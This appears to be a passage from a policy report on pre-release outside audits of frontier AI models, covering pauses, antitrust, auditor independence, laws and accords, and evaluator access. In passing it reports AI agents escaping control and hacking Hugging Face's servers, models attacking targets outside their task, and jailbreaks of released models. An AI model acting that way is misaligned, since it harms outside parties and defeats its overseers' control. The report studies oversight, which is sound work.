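A company that holds back a model loses customers to rivals that don't. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, as biologists did at the 1975 Asilomar conference on DNA research, but commercial rivals rarely do. It cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Anthropic and OpenAI had similar reasons to hurry, since both wanted to establish dominance before going public.

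This is a strong objection to relying on voluntary holds, and a reason to make holds binding. If every developer faces the same test, a careful company no longer has to choose between safety and market share. A developer that fails still falls behind those that pass, and it should, because that gives every developer a reason to fix problems before the audit.

A joint pause would remove this incentive, because a company gains little by being safer than its rivals if everyone has to stop when one model fails. Each company would also have an interest in how strictly the auditor treats its rivals. False alarms would stop each developer more often. Suppose five developers each submit a safe model, and each model has the same invented 10% chance of failing by mistake. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and any such failure would stop all five. If a joint pause required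 two independent failures of the same model, the chance of a mistaken pause would fall to about 5%.

A joint pause is easiest to justify when auditors have confirmed a danger that other developers' models probably share, such as a flaw in a common training method. Pausing the other developers achieves little if only one company's models have the problem.

No American rule could bind developers in China, and President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to them. The usual reply is an international agreement, but each side would need to verify that the other was complying. Brundage and colleagues think that doing so between the United States and China may take AAL-4, the level they considered infeasible in January. For now, any national regime has to be justified without a guarantee that foreign rivals will stop. Short holds on models that have failed probably can be, because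 a country would lose much less of its lead from them than from a general slowdown.

### Whether rivals may agree to pause

Competition law is a more immediate obstacle to the joint pause. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat some such agreements, including price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal whatever their justification. Courts judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

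A promise by several developers to stop releasing models could look like a limit on output under antitrust law. Holland & Knight doubts that any safety justification would make the promise lawful if a court classed it that way. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each decided its own timetable. Existing protections for joint research would only partly cover a pacing agreement.

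In September, Amodei suggested that some coordination would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that within days four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI. The complaint was based on the companies' public statements. The lawsuit doesn't settle whether such coordination is illegal, but it shows that executives can prompt a lawsuit just by publicly endorsing each other's proposals.

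AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports the replies of four current and former officials, who were mostly sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". His predecessor, Lina Khan, thought that existing laws could already handle dangerous or unvetted products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern.

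The officials are probably right about most of the procedure. Notice, access, testing, retests and publication take place between one developer and its auditor, and don't require rivals to agree on anything. Miller (2026) also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Sharing technical warnings has a precedent too. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise concerns.

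That statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the timing of product releases, as Mondaq points out, and the joint pause depends on their being allowed to. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, but they have little general guidance. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them when the newsletter AI Central covered the subject in *The "Safety" Cartel*. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities needed special protection. An American waiver would not be enough for companies that sell worldwide, and Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe has no body they could ask for one.

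A promise of good intentions is not enough to answer Ferguson's worry. As AI Central notes, a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can clear it. Established developers could choose tests that suit their own models or cost more than a newcomer can pay. The obvious remedy is to keep developers from setting the thresholds or judging the results. If a public body did both, and ordered any joint pause itself, the companies would be obeying it rather than agreeing among themselves to pause. This would make an exemption less necessary, although lawyers would still have to check how the companies behaved while the body was drafting its rules.

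### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that the developer chooses has a reason to be lenient even if its fee doesn't depend on the result, because it may want to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues say that letting companies pick their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. The incentive to be lenient would be stronger under a binding regime, since a developer would care far more about which auditor it got.

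Other fields benefit from limiting how much of an auditor's yearly fees may come from one client, and a common benchmark is 10% or 15%. There are too few frontier developers for this to work well. An auditor with five equal clients gets 20% of its fees from each, and would need seven to get below 15% and eleven to get below 10%. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors that also do other work.

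Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors to own shares directly in a company they audit, and would require a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a friendly auditor. AAL-3 also requires that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit. For example, all developers could be charged a levy and an independent body could assign the auditors, so that developers would neither choose their auditors nor pay them directly. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternative ways of paying by the end of 2026, but Anthropic and OpenAI still chose their own evaluators that autumn.

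Free audits are only a partial solution, because an unpaid evaluator such as METR still depends on the companies for access. A legal right of access would help it more than a fee from someone other than the companies.

Auditors also need oversight. The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee financial auditors after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit for AI. It would set standards, inspect completed audits, and fine auditors or remove their credentials. The government would give final approval to its standards, and many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Several contributors to the paper work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be natural candidates to do the audits. It is to their credit that they propose a body that could bar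 their own organizations from this work.

Auditors would also need some protection from lawsuits. A developer might sue over an honest finding that hurt its share price, and the legal costs could ruin a small nonprofit even if it won. Binding holds would make such lawsuits more likely, because a failed audit would directly cost the developer sales. Brundage and colleagues suggest shielding auditors who follow accepted practice, as long as at least one of the auditor and the developer remains liable when a model that passed later causes harm.

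## Accords and laws on outside assessment

Most proposals for binding audits rely on governments to make them compulsory, which the accords and laws adopted so far only partly do. These differ in whether they require an outside assessment, whether it must come before release, and whether anyone can then stop the release.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to ensure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and then an outsider checks them too. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

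According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company will work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This clause does not require the assessment to come before a release. An auditor could also confirm that the controls work as the company intended without asking whether they are strict enough, or whether the next model is too dangerous to sell.

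The accord also does not establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies will meet to set standards themselves. No outside body has authority to rule that an arrangement such as OpenAI's pilot contracts with evaluators falls short of the accord.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, considered it significant that every major American lab had committed to several layers of audits. He has a point, since a signatory that refused all outside audits would now be breaking a public promise, although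 the only penalty would be embarrassment. The signatories wrote that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law.

### The unpublished federal framework

The administration's other voluntary measure, which does concern releases, is an executive order on government reviews of advanced models that Trump signed in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that he had canceled a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier version and did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China.

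The earlier draft proposed a 90-day review window, according to PPC Land, and the signed order cut it to 30 days. That is just long enough for the 20 business days (28 calendar days) in the AEF-1 standard, but it would be too short for a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues.

The order required a framework for these reviews by 1 August, and a White House official told Semafor that it was finished on time. A few days later the administration briefed a handful of companies and told them it would not publish the framework, Semafor reported. Companies that were not briefed would have to decide whether to join a review without knowing its terms. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the plan a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

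Companies can decline the process, so "licensing" is a strong word for it. But the government has other ways to pressure a company that declines, such as the export controls it had just used to force Fable 5 off the market.

Semafor expected the framework to resemble existing evaluations, such as those CAISI conducts under its agreements with developers. If so, it would not give the government power to stop a launch, but the public cannot check this while the text remains secret.

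### California's disclosure law

*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework, which the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had already promised to do voluntarily. Large developers must also post a report before making a new frontier model available to third parties, according to the law firm Mayer Brown.

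The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the report must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could say so and still comply. Earlier proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI, according to the law firm Steptoe.

California's first AI safety law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law after vetoing Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047.

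Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap exists because developers must report only "critical safety incidents", which the law defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The only outside investigation of the attack was therefore one that OpenAI had agreed to, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. Exempting evaluations is reasonable as long as the behaviour stays inside the test, because developers provoke bad behaviour there on purpose, but much less so once a model has broken into another company's servers.

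### Other state laws and a federal bill

Two other California bills concern auditors. The 2025 version of SB 813 proposed state-approved private bodies that could certify developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm. That defence would also have given them a reason to look for a lenient certifier. The 2025 version of AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules against conflicts of interest. Neither version required frontier developers to hire an auditor.

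Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. A yearly audit is well suited to assessing how a company manages risk, which changes more slowly than its models, but poorly suited to assessing individual releases. Anthropic had at least three major launches between April and September 2026, so an auditor who came once that year could have examined at most one of those models just before its launch.

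New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies mainly on disclosure, as does California's SB 53. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the act closer to SB 53. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while SB 53 allows 15 days in most cases. The act does not require an outside audit before a release.

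The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a federal bill, has been before the House of Representatives since 23 July 2026 and currently imposes no duties. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements for frontier developers as proposals.

### The European Code of Practice

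European rules come closest to requiring an outside test before release. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning harms that could affect the whole European market. The Act does not require outside evaluators, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, does for companies that sign its safety chapter. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed the safety chapter, while Meta refused.

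Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model as part of the risk assessment they must complete before putting it on the European market. A company may skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

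The exception for similar models is sensible for minor updates, though the company itself makes the comparison. That exception would have been hard to invoke for a model like Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability had jumped. The exception for developers who can't find an evaluator encourages them to look early. But there are few qualified evaluators, and if several companies release models in the same month, developers may often be unable to find one.

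Under the Code, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so the evaluator has no veto. Since 2 August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

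Developers do not need the Commission's approval before a launch, so in practice it may act only afterward. But the Commission's powers are meant for this purpose, unlike the export controls that American officials used against Fable 5, and developers can read beforehand the grounds on which the Commission may use them.

### Giving legal force to a promise

SB 53 can make a developer's own promise to withhold a model enforceable, although it doesn't set a level of danger at which a developer must do so. It requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" their frameworks. Because they must implement what they publish, a company that breaks a promise in its framework can also break the law. SB 53 separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the company is following its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements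 made in good faith. California's Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation (overview in Morrison Foerster, 2025).

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before UK AISI had verified the repaired version. OpenAI's framework did not promise an outside retest whenever the company changed a model's safeguards, so the Attorney General had nothing to enforce. If the framework had included that promise, the release could have been a violation, and so could telling the public that the company had followed the framework.

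Fortune (2026) reported an early accusation of this kind in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. A watchdog group alleged that the company had broken its own safety commitments and therefore SB 53, which could have exposed it to millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The allegation illustrates how the law is supposed to work, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI broke it.

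The drawback is that precise promises become riskier to make than vague ones. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks and promises no delay in a close race against a careless competitor, so a release in either situation would not breach those parts of the policy. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. SB 53 limits this somewhat by listing subjects that every framework must address, but a company's lawyers will still prefer wording that does not commit it to act.

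A promise can also become binding through an agreement with a regulator. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, helped clear OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 in return for security commitments. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a POLITICO report, says these included a committee to review each model's safety and security. That committee is internal, so the agreement as described there did not require an outside assessment.

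### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, which his office called "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI tested its models (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

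The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. A breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice, so SB 53 could still support the state's case, but the accusation of deception doesn't depend on it. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw its experiments. The state alleges that the company actually ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face, and had not complied with its own internal policies.

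The suit therefore relies on the duty of every business in California not to mislead people about safety. This older duty covers statements a company makes outside its framework and incidents outside SB 53's narrow definition. The nuisance claim is based on the allegations that unsafe testing endangers the public and that the potential harm outweighs the tests' social value. It does not depend on any promise, so it could also apply to a developer that had never published a safety policy.

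OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This is a fair response to the nuisance claim, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests. It is a weaker response to the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told the public. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

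The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted each person misled by a statement. The orders Bonta seeks may matter more than the penalties. They would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*.

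Bonta could also subpoena the company, which evaluators such as METR cannot do. But he complains that OpenAI answered mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, even someone with a legal right to information may wait a long time for it, and an evaluator with four weeks before a launch would need a faster way to settle disputes over access.

### The instruments compared

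| Instrument | Does it require an outside assessment? | Must it come before release? | Can anyone stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Yes, as a voluntary promise to have the company's controls checked | No | No |
| Federal review framework | Only for companies that opt in; terms unpublished | Yes, with a 30-day window under the June order | No announced power |
| California SB 53 | No, but developers must disclose any outside role | The disclosure must | No; penalties for violations |
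| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2025 texts) | No; voluntary certification and a register of auditors | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | A yearly schedule does not ensure it | An audit duty alone gives no veto |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | No veto for outside evaluators |
| EU Code of Practice, with the AI Act | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | Yes | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
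| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | No duty unless Congress passes it | Not in force | Not in force |

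## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares ten actual or planned releases from 2023 to 2026. The trigger is whatever gave the developer or a government a reason to consider holding the model back.

| Model | Trigger | Outside testers | Access | Released version tested? | Who decided | What happened | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None; replication tests negative | ARC Evals and other experts | Early versions, no fine-tuning | No, by ARC | OpenAI | Release | Summary, then ARC's fuller account |
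| o1 | None | US AISI, UK AISI | Early version with tool errors | No | OpenAI | Release | Full joint report |
| Claude Opus 4 | Biology threshold not ruled out; Apollo's advice not to deploy | Apollo, both institutes, Deloitte | Early snapshot for Apollo | Not by Apollo | Anthropic | Release with stronger safeguards | Apollo's advice, but no institute results |
| GPT-5 | Precautionary High rating for biology | METR, UK AISI, SecureBio and others | Several checkpoints, helpful-only version | Launch candidates | OpenAI | Release with stronger safeguards | METR's report, OpenAI's summaries |
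| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's own hacking tests | METR, Epoch AI, UK AISI | Different checkpoints | Two checkpoints shared the name | Anthropic | Access for selected partners only | System card, UK AISI's results |
| GPT-5.5 | High rating for cyber; UK AISI's jailbreak | UK AISI, CAISI, SecureBio and others | Launch-like checkpoint and one that refused less | UK AISI could not verify the final safeguards | OpenAI | Release after changes to safeguards | OpenAI's summaries, SecureBio's report |
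| Claude Fable 5 | Amazon's jailbreak, after launch | UK AISI and others, then Amazon | Final safeguards for UK AISI | Yes | Anthropic, then the US government | Release, withdrawal, return | Test results, Anthropic's account of the withdrawal |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None; METR could not measure its time horizon reliably | METR, SecureBio, UK AISI | Final checkpoint, raw reasoning, version without guardrails | Yes, by METR | OpenAI | Release, at first to selected organisations | METR's and SecureBio's reports |
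| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical rating for cyber | UK AISI, Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio and others | Near-final version for Apollo, raw reasoning for UK AISI | Near-final versions | OpenAI | Release with restricted cyber functions | System card, later UK AISI results |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's own tests of whether it stayed within scope | None reported | None reported | No release | OpenAI | Cancelled release | News reports without scores |

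Developers made the original decision in all ten cases, and a government overrode one of them after the launch.

Developers responded differently to different kinds of danger. Every model that was withheld from general sale, or temporarily withdrawn from it, was restricted because of concerns about hacking or because it might act outside its authorised scope. Concern about biology led to stronger safeguards on Opus 4 and GPT-5, while tests of autonomy had no visible effect on any release. A likely reason is that tests can show hacking ability directly. A working attack on a current browser is already dangerous, whereas a good written plan for a weapon or a long time horizon on autonomy tests is only partial evidence of danger. Restricting a model that is good at hacking is also easier to justify commercially, because defenders still want to use it.

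### Four kinds of outcome

Fable 5 is the only clear case of an outside finding taking a model away from the public. Amazon's report on the model led to the government's order, but it came after the launch, so it was not a pre-deployment audit. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, but does not link them to an outside test. None of the ten cases contains public proof that an audit delayed a launch.

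Outside testers have more often improved safeguards without any known delay to release. UK AISI's reports led OpenAI to strengthen GPT-5's biology protections, and CAISI's led it to fix ChatGPT agent. GPT-5.5 is probably another example, though it is unclear whether the changes made after UK AISI jailbroke it delayed the launch.

Other findings became public without any visible effect on the release. These include findings from ARC's tests of GPT-4, the institutes' joint test of o1 and METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's finding about simulated supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra also had no visible effect on the release, although OpenAI later added a caution to the system card about its own, more reassuring test.

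A finding that doesn't affect one release may still improve the next model. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused more of the dangerous biology requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI had the GPT-5.6 result before it released Astra, so SecureBio may have contributed to the improvement, but OpenAI might have made the same changes anyway.

In the clearest cases, developers held back or restricted models mainly because of their own tests. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber functions and then cancelled GPT-6.1. Opus 4's biology safeguards mostly fit this pattern too, though outsiders helped build and grade some of the tests. A developer should usually find the worst problems first, because it has its model for months and can spend far more on testing than outsiders, so these cases don't show that outside testing is useless.

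### Influence that outsiders cannot see

In three cases a company held back releases or repaired a model after an outside warning, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the warning influenced the decision. Apollo advised against deploying an early version of Opus 4, but Anthropic had noticed the same behaviour. Weeks before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 for a similar weakness, UK AISI saw GPT-6 Astra attack targets outside its task. METR reported a sharp acceleration at Anthropic 25 days before the company paused new frontier releases.

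Confidentiality makes it hard to tell whether an audit affected a release. Evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish results from pre-release testing, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators, including CAISI and UK AISI for some government testing, prefer to keep their full findings private. If an evaluator privately warned a developer, and the developer postponed an unannounced launch by two weeks, the public would see only an ordinary release.

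The public record probably understates how often audits change a release, and it may also leave out warnings that developers ignored. Companies have more reason to publicise a flaw they fixed, as OpenAI did in 2025, than advice they rejected. CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, most without published results, and these could include many cases of either kind.

Developers could make some of this influence visible with little effort. Before testing, a developer could give the evaluator its planned launch date and a description of the planned safeguards. After release, the two could publish any changes to these plans and the reasons for them, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

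### How much time the testers had

Most publicly reported testing times are short. The table draws on miclchen's list, except for the last row, which comes from OpenAI's system card.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
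| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| | | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
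| | | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days |

An AI model compiled miclchen's list, so it needs checking. SecureBio's report confirms the dates for GPT-5.5. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that the longest outside access was between two and three weeks for both o3 and GPT-5, which also fits the list. The list covers only models with a published testing time, and those models may not be typical.

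The European Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint 20 business days before release but had to share preliminary results after 16. Every later evaluation period in the table is shorter. Other evaluators might have had longer with some of these models, but not with GPT-5.5, since OpenAI reported in its survey answer that the longest any outside tester had was three weeks.

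Short access can leave a developer without a verdict. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. It decided that the experiments it needed would take too long and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Giving no assessment was better than passing the model after a rushed evaluation, but the effect on the launch was the same because nothing required Anthropic to wait.

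METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from days in 2024 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Anthropic's evaluators had about a week or less for each model in the table. Testing time does not appear to have grown steadily as the models became more capable.

### Differences between developers

The AI Safety Index compares nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven experts graded them on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, before the launch of Fable 5. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment. Meta got a D+, xAI a D−, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F.

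The grades partly reflect how much each company discloses, because the Future of Life Institute had to rely on public documents and on answers from the five companies that returned its survey. The institute also campaigns on AI risk and chose the panel itself. The underlying comparison of outside testing is more informative than the grades.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Deepest access | Longest access | Payment | Publication |
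|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI, red-teamers | Helpful-only version | Two to three weeks | Offered to all; some decline | Evaluators need approval for pre-release results |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Filters off | Two to three weeks | Yes | Google's summaries |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Pre-release checkpoints with full written reasoning | Not given | Not given | Evaluators may publish after Anthropic's review |
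| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio and five others | Helpful-only version | Not given | Not given | Meta's summary of Apollo's findings |

Two reviewers on the panel considered OpenAI's risk assessment the broadest, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before UK AISI could verify the repaired safeguards. A long list of testers shows that a company looked for many kinds of problems, but it shows little about what the company did with the results.

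The timing of the tests also differed. OpenAI's outside testers finished their work on GPT-5.5 after the company had deployed it widely to its own staff, whereas Meta reported that testing of Muse Spark was complete before broad internal use. Meta's timing was safer, despite its lower grade.

None of the nine companies reported that outsiders had checked the quality and accuracy of its own dangerous-capability tests on the model under review. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports come close, but they assess the company's argument about one kind of risk. None of the companies ran a controlled human uplift trial on these models either. Anthropic had run such trials on Opus 4.6 but relied on red-teaming and automated tests for Opus 4.7.

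### Models with little or no outside testing

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing of its GLM 5 model before release. The institute found no public mention of such testing for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral's Large 3, and xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 specifies none. A company may have a model tested without disclosing it, but outsiders cannot judge the quality of undisclosed tests.

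A company's practice can change from one model to the next. Z.ai had reported evaluating GLM-4.6 with an outside partner, a research academy under a Chinese ministry. Meta mentioned no outside tests of Llama 4, then named eight testers for Muse Spark. xAI said in an earlier 2025 survey that it had commissioned no independent testing of the model in question. It then claimed that Grok 4's testers had more than five weeks of access, the longest period any company reported, but did not name them.

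In the same early survey, Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, ticked "yes" for outside testing but explained that it "intend[ed]" to share its model with evaluators it preferred not to name, so its answer described a plan rather than a completed test. Google reported giving the unnamed testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro three to five weeks of access. It named the testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro but reported a shorter period of two to three weeks. Outsiders can at least ask the named testers whether Google's account is accurate.

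### Evaluators' money and staff

The evaluators are growing quickly from a small base. METR announced in August 2026 that donors had committed around $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable, since donors may pay a commitment over several years. Pledges and yearly income also differed in 2024, when METR announced about $17 million from a single funding initiative, more than its total contributions for that year (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024).

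METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the new funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR had fewer than 50 full-time employees in October. If it placed six people at each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord, as it has at Anthropic, it would need 36, more than 70% of its staff.

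The companies are much larger than METR. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* cites an outside estimate of 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The estimate relies on public profiles, and all but xAI called it too low. Together, the four companies have over 200 employees for every person at METR.

AI cannot yet fill the gap by designing the tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR recently asked models to invent new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. AI can run tests and search transcripts, but a small number of people still have to decide what to test.

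Commercial evaluators are also expanding. Vals AI, which builds tests of how models perform in particular industries, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. Its growth adds to the field's capacity, though skill at measuring industry performance doesn't automatically carry over to testing for biological weapons risks or deception.

### Paid work, free work and dependence

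METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though it depends on them for access and free use of their models. Google pays its outside testers, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work on safeguards. OpenAI offers payment to all its assessors, though some decline. Google and OpenAI say that payment does not depend on the results, but a paid evaluator may still hope for another contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report might wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

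OpenAI's survey answers suggest that this worry applies most to Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular. OpenAI listed these three only as having no governance ties, whereas it listed CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having neither financial ties to it nor a material commercial dependence on it. The answers don't prove that Apollo, SecureBio or Irregular depends on OpenAI's money, but they don't rule it out. Anthropic says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

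Some critics object to where METR's donations and staff come from. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) points out that METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that several major donors have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk. METR's other donors include the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts, and it accepts no money from employees of the companies it evaluates. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports similar attacks on other evaluators.

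These ties would probably push METR in opposite directions. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe might welcome alarming findings, while former colleagues at the companies might encourage gentler ones. METR has mostly concluded that the models it tested posed a low immediate risk, which is hard to explain as a bias towards alarm. Hiring from the developers is difficult to avoid, because few other people have worked with unreleased frontier models.

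### Whether repeated access builds competence or deference

The case for repeated access is that evaluators get better at the work. CAISI used what it learned from early access to ChatGPT agent to find flaws in the released version. UK AISI could compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview because it ran both on the same simulated network. Apollo's experience with Opus 4.6 also supports continuing access, which would give an evaluator time to develop difficult experiments before the next deadline. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a policy nonprofit, expects companies and evaluators to find it hard to settle their relationship without government, but he told CNBC that doing so is "a muscle worth developing in the interim".

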